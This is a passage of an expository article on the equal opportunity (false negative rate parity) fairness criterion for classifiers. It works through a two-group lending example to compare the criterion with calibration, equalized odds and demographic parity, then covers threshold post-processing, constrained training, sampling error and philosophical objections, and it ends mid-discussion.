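# Equal opportunity (false negative rate parity) in machine learning, and its conflicts with calibration and accuracy

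## Error rates, base rates and calibrated scores

Equal opportunity, or false negative rate parity, is a fairness criterion for classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into classes. A classifier meets it if it rejects people who merit a favourable decision, such as loan applicants who would repay, at the same rate in every group. The groups are usually ones that anti-discrimination law protects, such as races or sexes. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) named the criterion.

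Equal opportunity can conflict with accuracy and with calibration, which means roughly that a given score corresponds to the same odds in every group. For classifiers that keep learning as new cases arrive, it can also conflict with mathematical guarantees about how many mistakes the classifier will make. Much of this conflict arises from counting the same people in different ways.

### From a score to a decision

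A binary classifier gives one of two answers about each case. A lender's classifier, for example, uses an applicant's features, such as income and credit history, to answer yes or no to a loan. Each applicant also has a true outcome, or label, which is whether they would repay or default. The lender cannot see this label when deciding. In what follows, 1 always denotes the favourable answer or label, so a granted loan is a 1 and an applicant who would repay has a positive label.

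Most classifiers make a decision in two steps. A statistical model first computes a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the label is positive. The classifier then answers yes if the score is above a threshold and no if it is below. Changing the threshold can change the decision without changing the model. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page from a course for programmers, illustrates this with a spam filter. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter removes an email that scores 0.51. At a threshold of 0.95, it lets that email through to the inbox but still removes one that scores 0.99.

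The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If both are equally bad, the best rule is to predict a positive label whenever its true probability, given the features, exceeds one half. *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, shows that this rule makes the fewest errors, and statisticians call it the Bayes classifier. If one kind of mistake is worse, the threshold shifts. Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt, in *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, suppose that a repaid loan earns a bank $300 and a default costs it $700. The bank then breaks even on an applicant whose chance of repaying is 0.7, and it should lend only above that.

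### A lender with two groups of applicants

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B, and a model that gives each applicant a score of either 0.8 or 0.2.

In group A, 500 applicants score 0.8, and 400 of them would repay. The other 500 score 0.2, and 100 of them would repay.

In group B, 200 applicants score 0.8, and 160 of them would repay. The other 800 score 0.2, and 160 of them would repay.

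The lender grants a loan to everyone who scores 0.8 and refuses everyone who scores 0.2, without needing to know which group an applicant belongs to. Any threshold between the two scores, including 0.5 and the 0.7 from the bank example, produces the same decisions. The rule is ordinary, sensible lending because, at that bank's prices, a loan to an applicant who scores 0.8 earns an average of $100, while a loan to one who scores 0.2 loses an average of $500.

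Each applicant falls into one of four cells in a table called a confusion matrix, depending on whether the lender approved the loan and whether the applicant would have repaid it.

| | Would repay (positive label) | Would default (negative label) |
|---|---|---|
| **Loan granted** | True positives: A 400, B 160 | False positives: A 100, B 40 |
| **Loan refused** | False negatives: A 100, B 160 | True negatives: A 400, B 640 |

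In each cell, "positive" or "negative" refers to the decision, and "true" or "false" refers to whether it matched the outcome. A false negative is therefore a person who would have repaid but did not get the loan.

All the standard rates are fractions computed from the counts of true positives (TP), false positives (FP), false negatives (FN) and true negatives (TN). They differ mainly in the denominator.

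| Quantity | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / everyone | 500/1,000 = 50% | 320/1,000 = 32% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | FN / (TP + FN) | 100/500 = 20% | 160/320 = 50% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 100/500 = 20% | 40/680 = 5.9% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / everyone | 800/1,000 = 80% | 800/1,000 = 80% |

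The base rate is the share of a group's applicants who would repay, and it does not depend on the classifier. The false negative rate is the share of would-be repayers whom the lender refuses. Many authors instead use its complement, the true positive rate or recall, which is 80% in group A and 50% in group B. The false positive rate is the share of would-be defaulters who get a loan.

Positive predictive value (PPV), or precision, is the share of accepted applicants who repay. Lenders watch it because it determines how the loan book performs. It is easy to confuse with the error rates, which are shares of the people who would repay or of those who would default. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* does so in passing when it defines the false positive rate as a share of the people predicted to be positive, which is 1 − PPV. In the lending example, that share is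 20% in both groups, so anyone using this definition would find no difference between them, although the actual false positive rates are 20% in A and 5.9% in B.

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. The lender makes 200 mistakes in each group, but the mix differs. Group A has 100 wrongful refusals and 100 bad loans, while group B has 160 wrongful refusals and 40 bad loans. Google warns that where only 1% of cases are positive, a model that always predicts negative is 99% accurate but useless. Similarly, a lender that refused everyone in group B would be right 68% of the time, with a false negative rate of 100%.

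The meaning of "equal false negative rates" depends on which outcome is coded as positive. *Classification* notes that credit-risk work commonly codes default as positive, since default is the event the model is meant to detect. This swaps the false positives and false negatives of the lending example. Studies of criminal justice also code the unwanted outcome as positive. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) examines COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, and codes reoffending as 1. A false positive in that paper is a person whom the tool rates high-risk but who does not reoffend. It corresponds to a false negative in the lending example, because in both cases the person deserved a better result than they got.

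### What calibration requires

A score is calibrated if it matches observed frequencies, so that 80% of people who score 0.8 have a positive label, and likewise for every other score. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) points out that this classical notion applies to the scored population as a whole. The lender's scores are calibrated in this sense because 560 of the 700 applicants who score 0.8 would repay (80%), as would 260 of the 1,300 who score 0.2 (20%).

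Calibration within groups is stricter, because the match has to hold in each group separately. If the 560 repayers among the high scorers had instead been 430 of A's 500 and 130 of B's 200, the overall figure would still be 80%, but a score of 0.8 would go with an 86% chance of repayment in group A and a 65% chance in group B. In the actual example, exactly 80% of the high scorers and 20% of the low scorers in each group would repay.

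Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that if a score of 0.8 corresponds to different odds in different groups, a decision-maker has a clear incentive to treat people with that score differently depending on their group. Elzayn and Goldin (2026) add in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* that when a score is miscalibrated, decisions about applicants are systematically less justified for one group than for the other.

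Definitions of calibration also vary. Chouldechova calls a score well-calibrated if people with the same score have the same rate of positive outcomes in every group. Under her definition, a score of 0.8 could go with a 60% repayment rate, as long as the rate was 60% in both A and B. The definitions differ only slightly, since relabelling the 0.8 as 0.6 turns the weaker property into the stronger one.

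A model can also be calibrated within groups without being trained for it. *Classification* describes a test in which a random forest, a standard type of model, learned to predict income from US census data for California, Texas and Florida. Its scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. In theory, this is expected when a model can detect group membership, directly or through other features. When it cannot, calibration by group generally fails.

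Calibration is a property of sets of people, so a score of 0.8 does not establish that any particular applicant has an 80% chance of repaying. A calibrated score can also be uninformative. If a lender gave everyone in group A a score of 0.5 and everyone in group B a score of 0.32, their groups' base rates, the scores would be perfectly calibrated within each group but would not distinguish between applicants in the same group.

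Calibrated scores do not guarantee equal PPVs across groups either. In the lending example, the PPV is 80% in both groups because every accepted applicant has the same score. With a finer range of scores, the accepted members of one group may score further above the threshold on average than those of the other. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with calibrated scores, base rates of 50% and 30%, and a common threshold of 0.5. The PPVs are close but unequal, at 73.1% and 68.5%. The false negative rates are far apart, at 28.2% and 52.6%, much as in the lending example.

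### How real lending differs

One way the example is idealised is that its table includes outcomes for people who never got a loan, which a real lender does not have. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 records from the lending company LendingClub, which cover 390,644 applications. Of these, 53,367 became loans, and 8,644 of the loans ended in default. About 84% of accepted applicants therefore repaid, but the false negative rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many of the 337,277 rejected applicants would have repaid. The rate is zero if none would have and 88% if all would have. The missing outcomes also affect the scores, because lenders often fit their models on accepted applicants only and then apply them to everyone, as *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) observes.

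The second idealisation is perfect calibration. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) linked the credit records of 301,536 people to demographic data and followed them for eighteen months. Higher scores were associated with fewer serious delinquencies in every group. But at similar scores, black borrowers had more delinquencies on average than other groups, and Asian borrowers had fewer than their scores predicted. How much these differences matter depends partly on how much miscalibration one tolerates. *Classification* plots figures from the same study and describes the groups' curves as reasonably well aligned.

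The pattern in the example appears in the Federal Reserve's figures. Hardt and colleagues applied one cut-off to everybody, a credit score of 620, which lenders commonly use for their better-priced loans. They counted anyone who fell at least 90 days behind on any account as a defaulter. Among people who did not default, black people were much less likely to clear the cut-off than white or Asian people.

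### The gap that remains

The lender's classifier violates equal opportunity because it refuses 50% of creditworthy applicants in group B but only 20% of those in group A. This happens even though the scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups, the lender applies the same threshold to everyone, and the two groups have equal repayment rates among accepted applicants and equal decision accuracy.

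The difference arises because half of B's repayers have low scores, compared with a fifth of A's. The 160 repayers the lender refuses in group B have the same score, 0.2, as 640 people who would default. The model can't tell them apart, so accepting more applicants at that score would add four defaulters for every repayer, on average. This leaves open whether the gap is still unfair and how much it would cost to remove.

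## What equal opportunity requires and how a classifier is made to meet it

The lender in the example refuses 20% of group A's repayers and 50% of group B's. Equal opportunity requires those two figures to match. To state this exactly, let Y be the true label, Ŷ the classifier's decision and G the applicant's group. A classifier meets the criterion, as Hardt and colleagues define it, if

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = A, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = B, Y = 1).

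The vertical bar means "given that", so each side is the chance that someone in that group who merits a yes gets one. This is the group's true positive rate (TPR), which equals one minus its false negative rate. In the lending example, the formula leaves out people who would default. The left side is 0.8 and the right side is 0.5, an opportunity difference of 30 percentage points.

A perfect classifier always meets the criterion, because it accepts every repayer in both groups. A classifier that accepts everyone or refuses everyone also meets it. According to a survey by Gajane and Pechenizkiy (2017), *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning*, Zafar and colleagues independently proposed an equivalent idea, called "disparate mistreatment", at about the same time.

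Exact equality is too strict a demand to make of real data. Suppose a sample contains two repayers from one group and three from the other. The first group's true positive rate can only be 0, 1/2 or 1, and the second's can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the rates match only if the classifier accepts all the repayers or none of them. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, use this example to motivate an approximate version with a tolerance α. They state it for a stricter criterion, equalized odds, but the part that concerns equal opportunity is simply

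|TPR of group A − TPR of group B| ≤ α.

The tolerance applies to rates among each group's repayers. If it applied to shares of all applicants, and B's repayers were only 1% of applicants, a 10% tolerance would let the lender refuse all of B's repayers.

### Equalized odds, demographic parity and predictive parity

Three other criteria compare groups, but they count different people. The table shows all four for the lender's original rule, which accepts everyone who scores 0.8.

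| Criterion | What must be equal | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Share of repayers accepted | 80% | 50% |
| Equalized odds | Share of repayers accepted, and share of defaulters accepted | 80% and 20% | 50% and 5.9% |
| Demographic parity | Share of all applicants accepted | 50% | 20% |
| Predictive parity | Share of accepted applicants who repay | 80% | 80% |

The rule meets only predictive parity.

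Equalized odds adds to equal opportunity the requirement that false positive rates be equal across groups. The decision must then be statistically independent of group among people with the same true label. Some researchers treat the added requirement as a separate criterion. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025), for example, lists it as "predictive equality".

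Demographic parity requires equal acceptance rates across groups, regardless of outcomes. Hardt and colleagues object that a lender could meet it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it accepted the same percentage of each. Demographic parity also rules out perfect decisions whenever base rates differ. A lender who could foresee every outcome would accept the 50% of group A and the 32% of group B who would repay, which violates demographic parity but meets equal opportunity.

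A short calculation shows when demographic parity and equalized odds can hold together. If p is a group's base rate, the classifier accepts a share p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR of the group. Under equalized odds both groups have the same TPR and FPR, so their acceptance rates differ by

(p of A − p of B) × (TPR − FPR).

This is zero only if the base rates are equal or the TPR equals the FPR, a result that *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) also derives. A classifier whose TPR equals its FPR accepts defaulters at the same rate as repayers, so it is useless for lending. Equal opportunity lets the false positive rates differ, so a lender can combine it with demographic parity, but only by accepting a larger share of defaulters in the group with the lower base rate.

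### Which error denies someone what they merit

The formula applies only to people with Y = 1, so it protects the right people only if Y = 1 means the outcome that merits good treatment. Hardt and colleagues mean outcomes such as repaying a loan or earning a promotion. A Carnegie Mellon University lecture, using pretrial detention as its example, describes the broader idea as equal measures of error across groups, then raises the question of which measures to equalize.

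In criminal justice, the error rate that equal opportunity equalises depends on how the outcome is coded. In Chouldechova's COMPAS data, 1 means reoffending, so the error that wrongly denies someone liberty is a false positive, and equal opportunity in its original sense requires equal false positive rates. Equalising false negative rates in these data would instead equalise the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low-risk.

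The same mistake is easy to make in credit. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (Charpentier, 2022) codes default as 1 and notes that credit scores then run opposite to the label, since a high score means low risk. With that coding, the false negative rate in the lending example becomes the share of defaulters who get loans, which is 20% in group A and 5.9% in group B. A reader who mistook these figures for rates of wrongful refusal would conclude that group A was treated worse.

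### Two different stories with the same statistics

Checking equal opportunity requires only each person's label, their group and the decision made about them. Hardt and colleagues call such a criterion "oblivious" because it ignores the features and how the model uses them. An outsider with those three facts can therefore measure the gap in false negative rates even when a company keeps its scoring formula secret. However, the same gap can arise in very different ways.

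Hardt and colleagues show this with two invented populations. Each has two groups of equal size, one in which about 88% of people would repay and one in which about 12% would.

In the first population, one feature, such as the language an applicant speaks at home, reveals their group but has no further connection with repayment. Another feature, such as past financial activity, reflects whether they will repay and differs between the groups only because their repayment rates differ. The most accurate score is the sum of the two features, so it adds a point for members of one group and subtracts a point for members of the other, which looks like profiling.

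In the second population, the chance of repayment depends only on wealth, and one group is wealthier. The most accurate score is based on wealth alone. Many people would find this score less objectionable, since the lender treats equally wealthy applicants alike.

Hardt and colleagues chose the numbers so that the label, the group and the most accurate score have the same joint distribution in both populations. A lender who accepted everyone with a more than 50% chance of repaying would refuse 2.3% of repayers in the better-off group and 50% in the other. An auditor would therefore find an opportunity difference of about 48 percentage points in both populations, and could not tell from the data whether the lender was giving applicants lower scores because of their background or because of their lack of money.

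The corrected scores are identical too. In the first population, the correction drops the feature that reveals the group. In the second, it adds a point to the poorer group's scores and subtracts one from the richer group's, which Hardt and colleagues compare to affirmative action. Seeing all the features would not be enough to tell the two populations apart, because wealth in the second behaves exactly like the sum of the two features in the first. That requires knowing what the features mean and what causes what. Hardt and colleagues therefore treat a violation as a reason to investigate, not as proof of unfairness.

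### Finding a threshold for each group

Hardt and colleagues' method for meeting the criterion keeps the trained model and changes only how its scores are turned into decisions. Each decision is based on the applicant's score and group. Researchers call this post-processing, and *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes it as a standard tool for imposing conditions on error rates.

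The method starts with an ROC curve for each group. The horizontal axis is the false positive rate, the vertical axis is the true positive rate, and each possible threshold gives one point. With a very high threshold the lender accepts nobody, so the point is (0%, 0%). With a very low threshold it accepts everybody, so the point is (100%, 100%). The lending example has only one threshold in between, which gives (20%, 80%) for group A and (5.9%, 50%) for group B.

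Equal opportunity requires both groups to be at the same height on this graph. The lender picks a common true positive rate, draws a horizontal line at that height, and finds the threshold where each group's curve crosses the line. If the score takes many values, the curves have no large gaps, so one fixed threshold per group is enough.

With a coarse score, the line may pass between two points. The lender can then apply one threshold to some applicants, chosen at random, and a different threshold to the rest, so that the group's average rates fall on the segment joining the two points. In practice, the lender accepts everyone above the higher threshold, refuses everyone below the lower one, and draws lots for those in between.

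The lender then chooses the common true positive rate that minimizes the total cost of mistakes in both groups. Hardt and colleagues show that as the rate increases, this cost falls to a single minimum and then rises, so a computer can find the minimum quickly by trying two rates, discarding the part of the range beyond the worse one, and repeating.

Equalized odds is harder to meet because the groups must have the same false positive rate as well as the same true positive rate. Their ROC curves may meet only at the end points, where the lender approves everyone or no one. The lender may then need to decide some applications by lottery, even with a fine-grained score.

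### Adjusting the lending example

The lender's scores are coarse, so the lender needs to decide some applications by lottery to give both groups the same false negative rate. It could accept fewer people in group A or more in group B.

To raise A's false negative rate to B's 50%, the lender can accept a random 62.5% of A's high scorers. Loans then go to 250 of A's 500 repayers, down from 400. To lower B's rate to A's 20% instead, the lender can accept all of B's high scorers and 60% of its low scorers, which adds loans to 96 repayers and 384 defaulters.

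The table compares both options with the original rule and with the most accurate rule that meets equalized odds. The equalized-odds rule accepts 67.6% of A's high scorers, all of B's high scorers and 8.1% of B's low scorers. The profit figures use the earlier bank's gain of $300 per repaid loan and loss of $700 per default.

| | Original rule | Fewer loans in A | More loans in B | Equalized odds |
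|---|---|---|---|---|
| FNR, A and B | 20%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 20%, 20% | 45.9%, 45.9% |
| FPR, A and B | 20%, 5.9% | 12.5%, 5.9% | 20%, 62.4% | 13.5%, 13.5% |
| PPV, A and B | 80%, 80% | 80%, 80% | 80%, 37.6% | 80%, 65.3% |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 74.4% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Profit | $70,000 | $51,250 | −$170,000 | about $21,400 |

Cutting loans to group A is the most accurate way to meet equal opportunity with these scores. It leaves every decision in group B unchanged and denies loans to 150 more of A's repayers. A standard objection to the criterion is that equality can come from making one group worse off. Accepting more of B's low scorers helps B's repayers, but it raises the number of wrong decisions in that group from 200 to 488 and turns the lender's profit into a loss.

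The lender can also choose a policy in between. A common false negative rate of 35% gives an accuracy of 70%. If the lender tolerates a gap of 10 points, it can accept 75% of A's high scorers and change nothing in B, which gives an accuracy of 76.3%.

### When adjusting thresholds is enough

Hardt and colleagues prove that changing the thresholds afterwards does no worse than building a fair model from the start if the score is the true probability of a positive label, given the features and the group.

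The argument starts with any classifier that meets equal opportunity, however it uses the features. A new procedure replaces each applicant's features with those of a random person from the same group with the same score, then applies the classifier to them. The score already contains everything the features reveal about repayment, so the replacement doesn't change the joint distribution of labels, decisions and groups, and the error rates stay the same. The new procedure depends only on score and group, so post-processing could have produced it.

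Real scores only approximate the true probability. Let d be the largest gap, across all thresholds and all combinations of group and label, between the share of people whose score is above the threshold and the share whose true probability is above it. If the loss from each mistake is at most 1, post-processing the approximate score gives an average loss at most 2√2 × d above the lowest achievable under equal opportunity. For d = 0.01, the added loss is at most about 0.028.

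The guarantee depends on having the score, not just the decisions. In one version of an example by Woodworth and colleagues, half of all people have a positive label, group membership matches the label for 90% of people, and a single feature matches it for 80%. The most accurate classifier uses group membership alone, accepting everyone in one group and nobody in the other. Post-processing those decisions can't distinguish people within a group, so it can only equalise the error rates by treating everyone alike, which lowers accuracy to 50%. A classifier that used only the feature would have met the criterion with 80% accuracy.

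Woodworth and colleagues also show that post-processing a score can fail in the same way if the model is limited to a few features. They conclude that training itself should account for the criterion.

### Profit under five rules for credit scores

Hardt and colleagues applied their method to the credit scores of the 301,536 people in the Federal Reserve's study, divided into Asian, white, Hispanic and black groups. They imagined a lender who breaks even when 82% of borrowers avoid default, so a bad loan costs about 4.6 times as much as a missed good one. They calculated the most profitable thresholds under each of five rules.

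| Rule | What the lender must do | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Nothing; it picks the best threshold for each group | 100% |
| Race-blind | Use one threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Accept the same share of non-defaulters in each group | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Accept the same share of non-defaulters and the same share of defaulters | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Accept the same share of each group | 69.8% |

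Equal opportunity reduced the lender's profit by 7.2%, less than a quarter of the reduction under demographic parity. Equalized odds reduced profit by more than twice as much as equal opportunity because the scores predicted default best for white people. Equal opportunity lets the lender use that greater accuracy to reject white applicants who would default, whereas equalized odds requires it to accept applicants who would default at the same rate in every group.

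The toy lender kept only 73% of its profit when it cut loans in A to meet the same criterion, partly because its score has only two values. With a fine-grained score, a small change in the threshold affects people close to the break-even point, on whom the lender makes or loses little. The toy lender instead has to turn away applicants worth $100 each.

The credit-score percentages are illustrative, because "default" here means default on any account a person holds, not just the new loan. At the 620 cut-off, about 18% of people defaulted on at least one account, but the chance of default on a new loan was about 2%. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader definition because it shows the difference between equal opportunity and equalized odds more clearly.

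### Training with the criterion built in

The main alternative to post-processing is constrained training, in which the learning algorithm searches for the most accurate model whose opportunity difference is within a set limit. Learning algorithms usually improve a model through many small changes, following the slope of its error, but a true positive rate has no useful slope. It stays flat until someone's score crosses the threshold and then jumps. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that this makes slope-following methods unsuitable for constraining it directly.

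One way around this is to replace the jump with a smooth S-shaped curve. Barthakur and Chamon (2025) do this in *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints*. They also give each constraint a weight, which they adjust after every training step according to how far the model still violates that constraint. Their framework can handle equal opportunity, although they tested it on demographic parity.

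Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints*, aim for equal opportunity by reweighting the training data. Their method, FairProj, modifies AdaBoost, an algorithm that combines many simple rules. In each round, AdaBoost gives more weight to people the rules so far misclassify, trains another rule on the weighted data, and sets that rule's vote according to its error. Before training each rule, FairProj changes these weights only as much as needed to give the positive cases in each group similar total weight. In the lending example, B's 320 repayers would count for about as much as A's 500. FairProj trains the new rule on the changed weights but sets its vote using AdaBoost's original weights.

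FairProj was tested on Adult, a dataset of 48,842 people in which the task is to predict income and the groups are defined by sex. Ordinary AdaBoost was 85.4% accurate, with an opportunity difference of 18.5 points. FairProj, at its tighter setting, cut the difference to 2.9 points, but accuracy fell to 80.4%. On COMPAS data, it reduced the difference between black and white defendants only from 18.8 to 16.9 points, a change well within the variation between random splits of the data.

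FairProj constrains the weights, not the decisions, so it does not guarantee that the finished classifier will have a small gap. Its guarantee about training error applies only if each rule's advantage over guessing exceeds a penalty for changing the weights. In one of the Adult tests, the average advantage was 0.133 and the average penalty was 0.326, so the condition failed. In practice, the rules lost almost none of their advantage, which suggests that the penalty greatly overestimates this loss.

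Asiaee and Aryan compared FairProj with exponentiated gradient, an older method that does constrain the decisions. Exponentiated gradient eliminated the gap on Adult, with an accuracy of 76.1%. But neither the gap nor the accuracy varied across ten random splits, as one would expect from a classifier that gives everyone the same answer.

The largest comparison favours post-processing. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained 1,000 models on each of five prediction tasks from US census surveys, using ordinary algorithms and several fairness methods. For each task, they took the model that was most accurate with freely chosen group thresholds, then adjusted those thresholds to meet equalized odds at different tolerances. At every tolerance, this model matched or beat all the others.

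Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons were often unfair to post-processing because they required it to equalise error rates exactly but let rival methods do so approximately, or gave the rivals a better underlying model. Fairness methods did contribute to the winning model on three of the five tasks, but by producing more accurate scores. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) reports a similar result for a different criterion on the Adult dataset, where adjusting an ordinary model's decisions beat a constrained-training method.

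Cruz and Hardt tested only tabular data, and the theoretical failures that Woodworth and colleagues describe could still matter on other kinds of data. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, beat a post-processing baseline by training the model to produce features that suit later threshold adjustment, though their target was demographic parity. They also note that post-processing lets the operator change the tolerance after deployment, whereas constrained training generally requires a new model. For a lender with tabular records and a good score, adjusting the thresholds is the sensible first step.

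### Estimating the gap from a sample

Whichever method the lender uses, it has to estimate the true positive rates from a sample, and only people with a positive label count. The standard error of the opportunity difference, which measures how much the estimate typically varies from sample to sample, is

√[TPR of A × (1 − TPR of A) / n of A + TPR of B × (1 − TPR of B) / n of B],

where n is the number of repayers in each group. With 500 repayers in A, 320 in B, and rates of 80% and 50%, this comes to 3.3 points. The usual 95% interval for the 30-point gap therefore runs from about 23.5 to 36.5 points. Someone who mistakenly used all 1,000 applicants in each group would get a standard error of 2.0 points and too narrow an interval.

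Sampling error matters more once the lender has tried to remove the gap. If both true rates were 50%, the standard error of the gap would be 3.6 points, and about one sample in twenty would still show a gap of more than 7 points. A sample with no gap also does not prove that the population has none.

Woodworth and colleagues calculate how much data is enough to distinguish exact equality from a gap of at least α. Their test raises an alarm if the gap in the sample exceeds α/2. It gives the right answer with a probability above 1 − δ if the sample contains more than

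16 × log(32/δ) / (α² × P)

people, where P is the share of the population in the rarest combination of group and label. In the lending example that is B's repayers, at 16%. Detecting a 10-point gap with 95% confidence would then take about 64,600 applicants. This is a worst-case guarantee that covers equalized odds as well. For equal opportunity alone, the ordinary standard error suggests that about 4,000 would do.

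Small groups make the problem worse. If group B supplied only 100 of the 2,000 applicants, it would have about 32 repayers, and the standard error of the original 30-point gap would rise to 8.9 points. A real lender also has to estimate how many of the people it refused would have repaid, and the formula leaves out that uncertainty.

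## Arguments for and against equal false negative rates as a test of fairness

The lender's original rule refuses 50% of group B's repayers and 20% of group A's. The argument that this gap is unfair has three premises:

1. A positive label identifies a person who merits the favourable decision.
2. People who merit it equally should face the same chance of refusal, whatever their group.
3. A group's false negative rate is the chance of refusal that its deserving members face.

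If all three premises are true, repayers in B face worse odds than equally deserving people in A. Critics have disputed each premise. Some of their objections refute the claim that fairness always requires equal false negative rates, but not the weaker claim that a gap in those rates is evidence of unfairness.

### Whether the label identifies merit

Often nobody can observe merit directly, so the label has to be something easier to measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an employer who wants reliable staff and judges reliability by references from earlier jobs. Former managers may be quicker to call a woman unreliable than a man who missed work equally often. Some reliable women then have a negative label, and equal opportunity does not protect them because it counts only people whose label is positive.

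In the lending example, this could mislead an audit. Suppose debt collectors declare a default sooner in group B than in group A. According to the labels, the lender correctly refused 640 people in B, but suppose 160 of them would have repaid on A's terms. B then has 480 real repayers, and the lender refuses 320 of them, so the true false negative rate is 66.7%, not 50%. If the lender cut loans to A until both measured rates were 50%, it would pass the audit with a real gap of almost 17 points. The audit would instead overstate the gap if the only mislabelled people were the 40 supposed defaulters in B who got loans, because B's true rate would then be 44.4%.

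*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) calls this problem label bias. Its main example is criminal justice, where the police arrest black and white people at different rates for the same offences, especially minor drug crimes. A model trained on arrests can therefore overstate the risk that black defendants pose. One common response is to predict arrests for violent crime instead, which researchers believe are less distorted. This addresses the bias in the label, which no condition on error rates can do.

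A label can also be accurate but a poor guide to what someone deserves. If past discrimination left a family with little wealth, a family member may be unable to repay a loan. Their negative label is then correct, and equal opportunity does not protect them because the false negative rate includes only people who would repay. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that a bank that turns them away compounds the earlier injustice. She considers this a moral reason against the refusal, but one that other reasons can outweigh.

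The premise also treats merit as fixed before the decision. Patty and Penn (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, contrast this with economic models in which people choose whether to invest in becoming qualified. In some of these models, two initially identical groups behave differently because of what employers and applicants believe about each other. If women expect an employer to reject them, fewer of them will train for the job. The employer could then accept qualified women and qualified men at equal rates, but the criterion would not count the women who never trained because of the employer's reputation.

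Most of these objections apply equally to calibration and predictive parity, which rely on the same labels. Demographic parity does not use labels, and Gajane and Pechenizkiy consider it useful where reliable labels are unavailable. For equal opportunity, the first premise needs a separate defence for each use. It is fairly plausible for repayment of a loan on standard terms and much less so for arrests.

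### What equality of opportunity demands

The second premise resembles the political ideal of equality of opportunity, but philosophers disagree about what that ideal demands. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) match several accounts of it to fairness criteria in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*.

The formal account, also known as "careers open to talents", requires decision-makers to judge applicants only on relevant qualifications. The lender's original rule meets this requirement because the lender never looks at an applicant's group. Group-specific thresholds, the usual way to equalise false negative rates, would violate it.

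Under substantive accounts, people must also have had a fair chance to become qualified. The philosopher John Rawls held that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever their background. Luck egalitarians, who object to inequalities that people did not choose, may go further and compare people with others of the same background. Heidari and colleagues illustrate the difference with two men who have five and seven years of education and two women who have three and five. A Rawlsian employer gives the man and the woman with five years the same prospects. A luck egalitarian employer gives the woman with five years the same prospects as the man with seven, because each has the most education among applicants of their own sex.

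To connect these accounts to classifiers, Heidari and colleagues define a person's advantage as

u = a − d,

where d is what the person is due and a is what they get. Rawlsian equality then requires that among people with the same d, advantage has the same distribution in every group.

Suppose an applicant deserves the decision that matches their label, so d = Y, and receives the lender's decision, so a = Ŷ. A repayer's advantage is 0 if the lender accepts them and −1 if it refuses them, so equal distributions of advantage among repayers require equal false negative rates. A defaulter's advantage is 1 if accepted and 0 if refused, so equal distributions among defaulters require equal false positive rates. Together these conditions are equalized odds. Other choices of a and d lead to other criteria.

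| Criterion | What a person is due | What a person gets | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | The true label | The decision | Rawlsian |
| Demographic parity | The same for everyone | The decision | Rawlsian |
| Equal accuracy | The same for everyone | A correct or mistaken decision | Rawlsian |
| Equal positive and negative predictive values | The decision | The true label | Luck egalitarian |

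Equal opportunity requires equal approval rates only among people who would repay. Its supporters need a further reason to ignore people who would default, who get loans more often in group A than in group B. They can argue that someone who would default has no claim to a loan, and so has no complaint if a lender mistakenly approves other defaulters but not them.

The last row points to a deeper disagreement about which applicants count as alike. Heidari and colleagues observe that the law holds all drunk drivers accountable for the risk they create, although only some of them crash. Similarly, if two loan applicants each have a 20% chance of repaying, and luck decides which of them keeps their job and repays, they merit the same treatment when they apply. Comparing only those who repay would then group people by their luck. Comparing repayers makes more sense if repayment reflects something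 already true of the applicant, such as prudence that the lender failed to detect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the principle of treating like cases alike supports both sides, because it does not specify which cases are alike.

Other egalitarians think equal false negative rates are too weak a test. Gajane and Pechenizkiy cite the objection that Rawlsian equality of opportunity cannot address stunted ambition. Someone who never applied because they grew up expecting rejection is not counted in any error rate. They also discuss the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's "equality of resources", which accepts unequal benefits only when they result from people's own choices. On that view, many people who would default through no fault of their own also have a claim.

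### Whose chance the rate measures

The third premise moves from a group's rate to an individual's chance. Castro and Loi object to this step in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, a reply to Sune Holm, who defends criteria of this kind with a principle from the philosopher John Broome. They argue that Broome's principle requires equal chances for individuals, which are different from equal rates for groups.

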